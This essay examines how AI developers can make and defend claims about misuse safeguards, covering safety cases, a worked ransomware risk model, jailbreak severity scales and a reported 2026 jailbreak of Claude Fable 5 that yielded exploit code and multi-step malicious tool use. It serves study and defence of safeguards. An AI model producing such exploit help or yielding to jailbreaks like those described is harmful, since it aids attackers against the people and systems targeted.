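Narrower proofs are possible. In 2023 Kumar and colleagues described a filter that checks a prompt repeatedly with pieces removed. If the filter flags a harmful request, it is certain to flag the same request after an attacker adds up to a fixed number of tokens at the end. The guarantee does not cover a reworded request, or one that the filter would miss without the added tokens. Covering longer additions takes more computing.

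### Removing the feature

A company comes closest to a guarantee when its product has no way to perform the forbidden act. Limner's maker could replace the box for written instructions with buttons that crop, straighten and brighten a photograph. An engineer could then read the code for each button and confirm that none of them draws new skin. The engineer would be checking conventional software instead of a generative model, but the product would lose nearly everything customers pay for.

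A system that blocks requests for a feature still has that feature. If Limner refused photographs of people but kept its image generator, the refusal would sometimes fail. The rerouting in Opus 5.5 has the same limitation, because the system must detect a cybersecurity task before sending it to the older model.

Even removing a feature may prevent less than it seems to. Claude Fable 5.1 outputs only text, so it cannot directly return a photograph, but it can write code that draws pictures. That code is unlikely to produce a convincing fake photograph, but "Claude has no image generator" is still a safer claim than "nobody can use Claude to make an image". The company would also have to remove the feature everywhere it is available, including old versions of its app and any programming interface that still accepts requests.

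### Never training the ability in

Developers can also try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model. Anthropic took a step in this direction with Claude Opus 5. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, writes that Anthropic deliberately avoided training it on cybersecurity tasks, and that its classifiers trigger 85% less often than those on Fable. Customers therefore benefit from the missing training, because a less dangerous model needs less restrictive filters. (Some of the difference comes from a change in policy that lets users analyse source code.)

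Opus 5 could still turn software flaws into working attacks, though less often than Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts to approved users. In a test that Anthropic developed with Mozilla, the models tried to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser, which ran without its full defences. Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 trials and Mythos 5 in 221. In another test, Opus 5 found software flaws about as often as Mythos 5 did, but it achieved the most serious kind of attack in four cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Model size may explain part of the gap.

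In its system card for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model's cyber skill probably comes from its general abilities, which would likely explain why leaving out the training is not enough. Somebody who understands software well enough to repair it can often see how to break it, and the same seems to hold for models.

thezvi predicted that avoiding cyber training "won't work for long". About two months after Opus 5, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which Anthropic says matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 in every cyber test it reports. That fits the prediction, although Anthropic may also have changed how it trained the newer model.

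Filtering training data is more promising where the danger lies in specialised facts. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. The models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected only by later safety training. This resistance matters especially for models that anyone can download, since users can switch off any filter outside the model.

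But the models could still use dangerous information when a prompt or search tool supplied it. They were also small, with 6.9 billion adjustable weights, and a larger model might work out more of the missing material. The experiment supports the claim that filtering can remove knowledge and make it hard to restore, but not the claim that a commercial chatbot connected to the internet cannot help with dangerous tasks.

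An image generator is a harder case, because the ability to draw bodies is useful for many harmless pictures. Stability AI filtered sexual images from the training data for its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, which made the model worse at drawing them, and the company loosened it for version 2.1 two weeks later. Limner's maker would also have to choose how strictly to filter, and would still have to test the filtered model.

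### Restricting who has access

The remaining option is to keep the ability but let fewer people use it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted. Biologists can apply through one verification programme, and the September system card says security professionals will be able to apply through another.

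This lets a company claim that "no unapproved account can send requests to this model", which an auditor can check by examining the code that controls access, the list of approved accounts and the logs. The claim is only about who can send requests, so its truth doesn't depend on how the model would respond.

Restricting access to approved users offers no protection against a dishonest approved user or a thief who steals an approved user's password. Outsiders may also try to copy a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers and training another model on them. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic added a safeguard to Opus 5.5 to make this harder. If someone steals the model's weights, the company's account rules no longer apply.

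Testing access restrictions also requires a complete list of the ways people can use a model's abilities. Mythos 5.1 powers Claude Security, which scans software for flaws and is available to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Those customers do not have direct access to the model, but an auditor would have to test Claude Security as well to find out what unapproved people can do with the model's abilities.

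## Building and judging a safety case for safeguards

Few AI products are so restricted that an auditor can check a claim about misuse from access records alone. For most, the developer has to combine filter tests, account controls and estimates of who might attack, and explain why together they make the product safe enough. Engineers call such an explanation a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) borrows the British Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so a case can succeed even if the developer expects some failures.

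### Where safety cases come from

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Britain required them for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, four years after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and for railways in 1994. Companies also write them for aircraft and automated driving.

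Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal and the company explains how its design meets it. That suits a technology that changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules. But the company is arguing about its own product and badly wants a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had missed serious dangers. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that only confirms a decision already made.

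Long (2026) notes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety assurance usually concerns the intended use of a system in specified conditions, not deliberate attack. AI safeguards must also withstand attackers who can study them beforehand, a problem most engineers do not face. Engineers who test aircraft engines against bird strikes, for example, do not have to plan for an adversary.

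### The parts of a case

A case for Limner might begin with the claim that strangers use it to make fake nude pictures of fewer than a stated number of people a year. Limner's maker would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the output filter catches nearly all of these pictures and that every interface to Limner uses the filter. The evidence would include test results and configuration records.

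The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, such as why 20 test photographs are a good guide to strangers' holiday pictures. The assumptions are what the case relies on without proof, perhaps that nobody has published a better jailbreak since the test. The case should also record doubts that would defeat the claim if they proved correct. One such doubt might be that the filter works less well on dark-skinned people because most people in the test photographs were light-skinned.

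People writing a safety case can easily leave out the argument that explains how the evidence supports a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) for attaching evidence directly to a claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Many engineers draw their cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to its supporting arguments and evidence. This makes missing arguments easier to spot, though it cannot show whether the arguments included are any good.

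Whoever writes a safety case must also decide what counts as part of the system. Long warns that too narrow a boundary leaves some risks out of the case. If Limner's maker covers only its own website and app, it has not argued that it is safe to supply the companies that buy access through the programming interface.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* distinguishes three arguments that a system will not do something harmful. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system lacks the skill. In a control argument, the developer claims that existing safeguards prevent the harm, and in a trustworthiness argument, that the system would behave well even if it could do otherwise. Limner's maker sells the skills involved, so it cannot argue inability and its case depends on control.

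Feakins and colleagues complain that cases for advanced AI rely too much on tests just before release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in testing. The same criticism applies to a Limner case that contains only red-team results. The case should also explain why the maker kept free-text editing of people's photographs, which alternatives it rejected and what it did about the training data.

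### Clymer's example, step by step

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public example of a safety case for misuse. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help amateurs cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to show that the assistant, with safeguards, adds less than a stated amount of expected harm. Some AISI researchers took part in the work, and AISI presents it as one possible approach among several.

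The developer first describes the attackers. In the example, they are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of work. Experts then write a set of harmful requests that represent the help these attackers would need.

A red team tries to get those requests answered, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer by how helpful it is compared with the unprotected assistant's answer. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they fulfilled and how long it took. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the expected attackers, earn bonuses for succeeding and own no shares in the developer.

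When the developer would have banned a tester's account, it tells the tester and adds a time penalty instead. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to estimate the effort needed to obtain more answers.

The next step converts this effort into harm with an "uplift model", which estimates how much more harm attackers would do with the assistant than without it. Expected yearly harm is

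R = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from each success. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* weeks of work, and *f*(*t*) describes how long different attackers are willing to continue. The integral is therefore the average attacker's chance of success.

Safeguards change *p*(*t*) by using up the attacker's time. If an attacker could make *Q* harmful requests a week to an unprotected assistant, and getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) extra weeks, then

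*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

Attackers make the same progress as before but take longer. The developer calculates the harm with the protected assistant, subtracts the harm that would occur with no assistant, and compares the difference with the threshold.

### The example in small numbers

A hypothetical chatbot could help amateurs write ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Each year 100 amateurs try. Seventy are willing to work for 4 weeks, 25 for 12 weeks and five for 40 weeks, a total of 780 weeks. Each week of work adds 0.1 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success without a chatbot, and one percentage point with an unprotected chatbot. The expected number of successful attackers a year is therefore 0.78 without the chatbot and 7.8 with it.

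An attacker using the unprotected chatbot would ask ten harmful questions a week. The red team needs two extra weeks to get ten answers past the safeguards and would have lost five accounts in the process. Replacing each account takes a working day, which adds another week. One week's worth of help therefore takes four weeks to get, so the 780 weeks yield only 195 weeks of useful work, and 1.95 attackers succeed. Subtracting the 0.78 who would have succeeded anyway leaves 1.17 extra successes a year. If the company's threshold is 1.5, the chatbot passes.

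(The formula that Clymer and colleagues print for harm without an assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected one, apparently by mistake. Anyone who copied it would subtract 7.8 instead of 0.78 and conclude that releasing the chatbot reduces crime.)

| Assumption changed | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.17 |
| Evading the safeguards takes two extra weeks per ten answers instead of three | 1.82 |
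| Twice as many people try | 2.34 |
| Each attacker spends the three extra weeks only once, then works freely | 4.02 |
| A universal jailbreak is public all year | 7.02 |

The answer depends most on whether attackers can reuse a jailbreak. If one is public all year, the chatbot adds six times as much harm as in the original calculation. Even if nobody shares jailbreaks, the safety case fails badly if each attacker can keep using one they have found.

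A red team that stopped after ten answers could not tell the first row from the fourth, because in both rows the first ten answers took three extra weeks. Testers therefore have to continue after their first success and record whether the next answers are easier to get. They should also have an amateur try a successful attack, since real attackers can copy an expert's jailbreak. For the same reason, Clymer and colleagues let testers search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets.

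The decimals make the result look more certain than it is. Nobody knows how many people will try; the case assumes 100 and would fail if more than 128 did. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and much of the evidence they list is expert assessment. Feakins and colleagues report that the vast majority of analyses in such AI safety cases are qualitative, which avoids false precision. But a case that calls a risk "low" without a number is hard for a reviewer to dispute. A better case would give a range for each estimate, record who supplied it and state the value at which the conclusion changes.

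Meeting a threshold may not be enough, because British safety regulation also requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". This means adding a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. By that standard, a company whose chatbot led to 1.17 extra successes a year would still have to add a cheap filter that could halve that number.

### Monitoring after release

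The risk estimate can become wrong within a day of release if somebody publishes a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore include three policies in the safety case. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, continues red-teaming while the assistant is available, and corrects a dangerous deployment within a month. If the developer cannot repair the safeguards in time, it restricts access.

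They simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attackers need time to use the extra help, so a month's delay is acceptable. They call the month arbitrary, and the ransomware example shows why a developer should not copy it. In that example, each useful week immediately adds to an attacker's chance of success. If a universal jailbreak were public for one month of the year, the expected total would rise from 1.17 to about 1.66 extra successes, above the threshold of 1.5. Repairing the flaw within two weeks would keep the total at about 1.4.

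The method is a poor fit for Limner. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case is difficult to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave very fast harms to future work. A stranger can use Limner to make a fake nude picture of a woman in a minute and send it to her employer before any monitoring team has read the alert. Limner's maker would have to count expected victims instead of weeks of work, and would need to be able to turn off editing of people's photographs within hours in an emergency.

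### Turning "impossible" into a claim that can be defended

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world is "probably infeasible". It recommended a clear, checkable argument, ideally for a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Limner's maker can treat its own absolute claim in the same way. "Nobody can use Limner to undress people" might become:

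"On 1 March, fewer than 5% of adults without special training could make Limner produce a realistic picture exposing an intimate part of an identifiable person, if they spent up to five hours on each of its four surfaces and used any technique published by that date."

This version names the output, surfaces, attacker, effort and date. Leaving out any of them would bring back part of the absolute claim. Without the date, for example, the claim would also cover jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

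The company can also use the claim to work out how much testing it needs. The original Limner test plan includes only three ordinary customers, far too few to support the 5% figure. Supporting it would take 59 customers who resemble the people in the claim, work separately and all fail. Paying them $40 an hour for 20 hours each would cost about $47,000. One likely objection is that paid strangers try less hard than a vengeful former partner would. A large bonus for success would reduce this doubt but may not remove it.

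Even if the claim is true, Limner may not be safe enough. If 10,000 people a year make this much effort, up to 500 could succeed. A good case therefore connects the bounded claim to the number of people harmed and includes separate evidence about more skilled attackers.

The authors should also decide in advance what would make them withdraw the claim. Otherwise, the people who argued for releasing the product may find reasons to dismiss new evidence. For Limner, the triggers might be a published technique that works on any of the test photographs, a new model, a new surface or three confirmed victims in a week. Each trigger needs a deadline and a named person who must act. If nobody responds in time, Limner should switch off the affected feature automatically.

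### What developers and official bodies ask for now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for Safeguards Reports, which contain many of the parts of a safety case. Each report covers how severe harm could occur, which safeguards address each possibility, how well those safeguards work, what risk remains, and the limits of the evidence. The framework concentrates on three areas of frontier capability, including biology and chemistry, so a company cannot use it as a ready-made safety case about intimate images.

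OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks under California law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. It draws on emerging standards such as ISO 42001, which concerns how an organisation manages its AI. A company could follow good management procedures and still have a filter that is easy to bypass, so certification to that standard is weak evidence that the filter works.

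On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment, so they are not a template for judging safeguards against misuse by users.

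Some of the proposals would still improve a misuse case. OpenAI recommends storing records of what AI agents did so that nobody can alter them later. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would also be held accountable for the safety case and any incident response in their performance reviews. This would give them a reason to find mistakes early, although it might tempt them to describe an incident as minor.

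OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These reviewers are further from the product than the team that built it, but they belong to the same organisation. An outsider cannot tell from their approval whether they saw all the failed tests.

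British guidance remains voluntary. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, AISI said it would work with companies on practices that could later inform formal standards, but did not intend to impose requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice must justify to the AI Office the level of risk they accept.

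Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises proposals to let AI companies continue unless third-party auditors find their safety cases unconvincing. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under strong commercial and political pressure. Companies would then probably carry on as before, with the auditors' approval.

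Westover is mainly concerned with the pace of AI development, and his objection is weaker against a narrow claim about safeguards. An auditor can attack Limner for five hours and see whether it produces the picture. But the auditor still needs judgement to estimate how many people will attack it and to decide how much harm is acceptable. The pressure Westover describes also exists if the company chooses and pays its auditor.

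Independent reviewers therefore need the complete logs, the exact version on sale and permission to run their own attacks. A court can grant an opposing expert this access in confidence. If a company refuses all such access, its undisclosed tests should count for very little.

A safety case also benefits from an opposing argument. Some researchers have suggested reviewing it alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which their inventors had meant to replace safety cases. That is a reason to be cautious about adopting them as a general engineering method. In a lawsuit, however, the claimant is already arguing that the system is dangerous, and the company would do better to find the weak points first.

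### A reviewer's checklist

| Question for the reviewer | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Does the main claim specify the output, surface, attacker, effort and date? | It uses words such as "robust" or "cannot" without limits |
| Who chose the threshold, and when? | The company chose it after seeing the results |
| Why does each piece of evidence support the claim? | A list of tests appears with no explanation |
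| Did the testers use the version now on sale, on every surface the claim covers? | The tests used a stricter setting or an older model |
| Did the testers check whether a successful attack could be reused or copied? | They stopped after the first success |
| Which assumption changes the answer most, and at what value does the case fail? | Every estimate is a single figure |
| How many people could still suffer harm if the claim is true? | The case gives only a percentage |
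| Which doubts did the authors record, and how did they answer them? | There are none, or the author of each claim also dismissed the doubts about it |
| Which outsiders saw the full logs and ran their own attacks? | They saw only a summary, or they profit if the product launches |
| What would make the company withdraw the case, who would act and how quickly? | It promises "continuous monitoring" without a deadline |

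## Responding to a reported bypass: the Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic said at the launch that it was probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Three days later the US government restricted both versions because of a jailbreak report, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July.

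### From the release to the end of the order

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already found a weakness. In a 9 June post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), AISI's red-team lead, Xander Davies, said his team had taken a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got the model to give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a task in which the model used software tools. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic disclosed the same result in its model card for Fable 5.

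Amazon made the report that alarmed Washington. According to The Wall Street Journal, as cited by SiliconANGLE, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic says that the researchers prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and that in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon does not appear to have published its report, so the technical details come only from Anthropic.

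Accounts also differ on what the government asked for next. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to repair Fable 5 or withdraw it, and Amodei declined. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily. The difference matters because refusing to repair a known fault is much harder to defend than wanting to keep selling the model during the repair.

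On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written evidence. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS.

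Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it for a selected group, which Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the conditions in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. None of the reported conditions sets a maximum attack success rate.

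### Reproducing the finding and comparing it with weaker models

A developer that receives a report like Amazon's should first reproduce the finding from the reporter's log on the same version and surface. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It did not deny that the technique worked, but disputed how much it would help an attacker.

Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models. It says that many of them, including Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8, also found the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models tested on the single exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, a criminal would have gained little from bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, because an easier tool could have done the same job.

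The comparison is a good idea, but its value depends on whether the weaker models received exactly what Fable 5 received, with no hints. Recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a large program. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. The greater danger was that the same technique might lead Fable 5 to flaws that no weaker model could find. Testing for that would mean taking flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot, and counting how many Fable 5 finds when the technique is applied. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account gives no result from such a test.

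CNAS recommends that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, run such checks themselves. They would reproduce each reported attack, try variants and test it on other companies' models before judging its severity. Independent testing would have been valuable in June, when the only published comparison came from the company under suspicion.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's argument that the bypass was minor also depends on how it sets its classifiers. A classifier might score each request from 0 to 100 for danger, with every harmful request scoring at least 80. If the developer blocks only requests that score 80 or more, a rewording that lowers the score by one point could let a harmful request through. If it blocks everything from 50 upwards, an attacker has to lower a harmful request's score by more than 30 points. A rewording that lowers scores by 20 points would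 then release a harmless request that scored 60, but not a harmful one that scored 85.

The scores from 50 to 80 are the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In a later post, Anthropic says it aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits, which professionals also do when they test a client's defences. It classes finding flaws that other tools can already find as "low-risk dual use". It allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin. It does not intend to block ordinary debugging or the repair of known flaws.

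By these definitions, most of what Amazon reported falls inside the margin, if weaker models could indeed find the flaws. The exploit demonstration is harder to place there, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk uses and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, yet the reported technique produced one. Anthropic can reply that defenders use short demonstrations to confirm that a flaw is real, and that every model it tested could write this one. That is a reasonable argument that little harm resulted, but the safeguard still seems to have let through a kind of output that Anthropic meant to stop.

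It is also unclear how serious AISI's result was. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were all minor, but Davies had described malicious answers and several steps of malicious tool use, which sounds worse than routine defensive work. AISI may have counted some fairly harmless outputs as malicious, but an outsider would need examples to tell.

Anthropic also claims that Fable 5 provides none of the unique offensive abilities of Mythos 5. Because the two share one underlying model, this is true only while the safeguards work. This claim is much stronger than the admission that some jailbreaks will succeed, and one reproducible attack that unlocks a Mythos-level ability would refute it.

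### Four criteria for severity

To settle such disputes, Anthropic and its partners, which include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A top score means that it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
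- Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack once they have it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

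If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example because no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it.

This example compares two invented bypasses. The first is a sentence, popular on social media, that makes a protected model list software flaws that free scanning tools also find. The second took specialists two months to develop, and they reported it in confidence. It makes the model write working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many kinds of software. For simplicity, the table scores every criterion from 0 to 4.

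| Criterion | Popular sentence | Specialists' technique | Specialists' technique after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Result | Informational, because the gain is zero | Serious | More serious |

Without the stopping rule, the popular sentence would tie with the specialists' technique. The rule prevents this only when the sentence scores exactly zero for the advantage it gives attackers. If it scored one point, its total would be 10, and a nearly useless sentence would outrank a secret method for writing dangerous attacks. Adding the scores with equal weights is therefore a weakness. Multiplying the likely damage by the number of people able to cause it would be closer to the actual risk. Reviewers can correct the order by raising the level of the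 specialists' technique, but the ranking then depends on their judgement again.

The score also depends on when it is calculated. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found it before then would have given an attacker a large advantage. Scanners and existing models can now find it, so a model that does so gives no added advantage, according to IT Brief New Zealand's report on the draft. A reviewer should ask for a score's date and the tools used for comparison.

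Measuring the gain against other models means that if one competitor sells an equally capable model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of a well-protected model scores close to zero, because attackers could use the competitor's model instead. This describes the extra risk correctly, but it lets every company excuse its own failures by citing a competitor's weak safeguards.

The criteria also work badly for Limner. People can already make fake nude pictures with other software, so a bypass that lets users undress anyone in a photograph would score zero for capability gain and count as informational. The woman in the picture suffers the same harm whether or not another tool could have made it. Limner's maker should give most weight to how many people could use the bypass and how many victims they could reach.

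CNAS proposed slightly different criteria, including "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long task the model carries out on its own. Depth would have distinguished AISI's result after a few hours from its result two days later.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the association of AI developers, published version 1.0 of a framework for grading cyber jailbreaks. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists four criteria: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. They are nearly the same as Anthropic's. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the framework to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. The forum calls this an initial release, plans to test it on different jailbreaks, and is taking public comments until 21 December. A court can use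 the framework to see what developers consider important, but should not treat it as a settled standard.

### Patching and testing the patch

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

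The 99% figure would be more informative if Anthropic had said how many attempts it made and how often the technique worked before the repair. Reaching 99% is a much larger improvement if the old safeguards never stopped the technique than if they already stopped it 95% of the time. It is also unclear whether a "case" is a single prompt or a whole conversation.

The more serious limit is in the words "specific technique", because the classifier learned from that very attack. A better test uses variants written by people who have not seen the training examples. They might change the wording, the language or the target, or spread the request over several messages. The developer should also send harmless requests to both versions. The results for a patch to Limner might look like this:

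| What the testers send | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| The reported instruction, 1,000 times | 620 forbidden pictures | 6 forbidden pictures |
| 50 new variants, 20 times each | 480 forbidden pictures | 210 forbidden pictures |
| 10,000 harmless edits | 150 refused | 390 refused |

Limner's maker could truthfully say that it now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but somebody who changes the wording still succeeds about one time in five. If customers request 100 million harmless edits a year, the patch blocks another 2.4 million of them. A maker that saw these results should keep working on the filter, and might turn off editing of people's photographs in the meantime.

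Anthropic admits that its new classifier blocks harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, reports that users complained of tighter restrictions on coding and basic biology questions. The biology complaints probably concern other filters, since Anthropic designed this classifier for cybersecurity.

Outside evidence about the repaired model is favourable but indirect. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", which is praise rather than a measurement. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in July, but they did not set out to defeat this patch.

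The last step is to tell the reporter the result and to notify other developers of any technique that may also work on their models. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards with it for independent testing. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### Whether a narrow bypass justified the order

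The government had some good reasons to act quickly. Anthropic itself says the underlying model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. AISI had made worrying progress within hours, a large technology company had reported a second method, and, if Sacks is right, Anthropic had refused to repair or withdraw Fable 5. A suspension is also reversible, unlike the spread of a dangerous technique. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* adds that officials may have feared that a China-linked group would reach Mythos through the bypass, but its sources for this are anonymous.

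The order was nevertheless a poor fit for the problem. A jailbreak works equally well for American criminals, whom the order did not cover. The order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped with the repair. It also seriously disrupted legitimate users. SiliconANGLE reported that Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, said dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight.

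The government had not treated similar findings the same way. CNAS notes that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, yet the June order was the first to use export controls against an AI model. Anthropic warned that the standard behind the order would stop nearly all new releases. That is true if the standard allows no jailbreaks, but a government could instead set a limit on their severity.

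Anthropic could also have taken the less drastic step of sending every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 until the patch was ready, leaving Fable 5 available for other work. Some dangerous requests would have been misclassified and reached Fable 5, but far fewer people would have lost a useful product.

The order was disproportionate if Anthropic's account of the bypass is accurate, and officials have published no evidence of a broader problem. They lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had a classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. This suggests that the problem was fairly narrow, although commercial and political pressure may also have influenced them. Anthropic deserves some criticism too, because a company that expects jailbreaks should agree with the government beforehand on how quickly it will repair one and what it will switch off in the meantime.

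### Whether a company may grade its own failure

A developer has to make the first assessment because it has the logs and the model and can start within minutes. But in June Anthropic had an obvious interest in a low grade, because it had just filed for a stock market listing and its most capable public product was offline. If one accepts Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, Amazon's bypass would score zero for capability gain on the scale Anthropic helped write, and the scoring would stop at "informational". The rule that reviewers can only raise a score does not protect against a first assessment that is too low.

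The other parties had their own interests too. Amazon sells access to Claude but also competes with Anthropic, and the administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Outside researchers may exaggerate a finding to earn a reward or attention.

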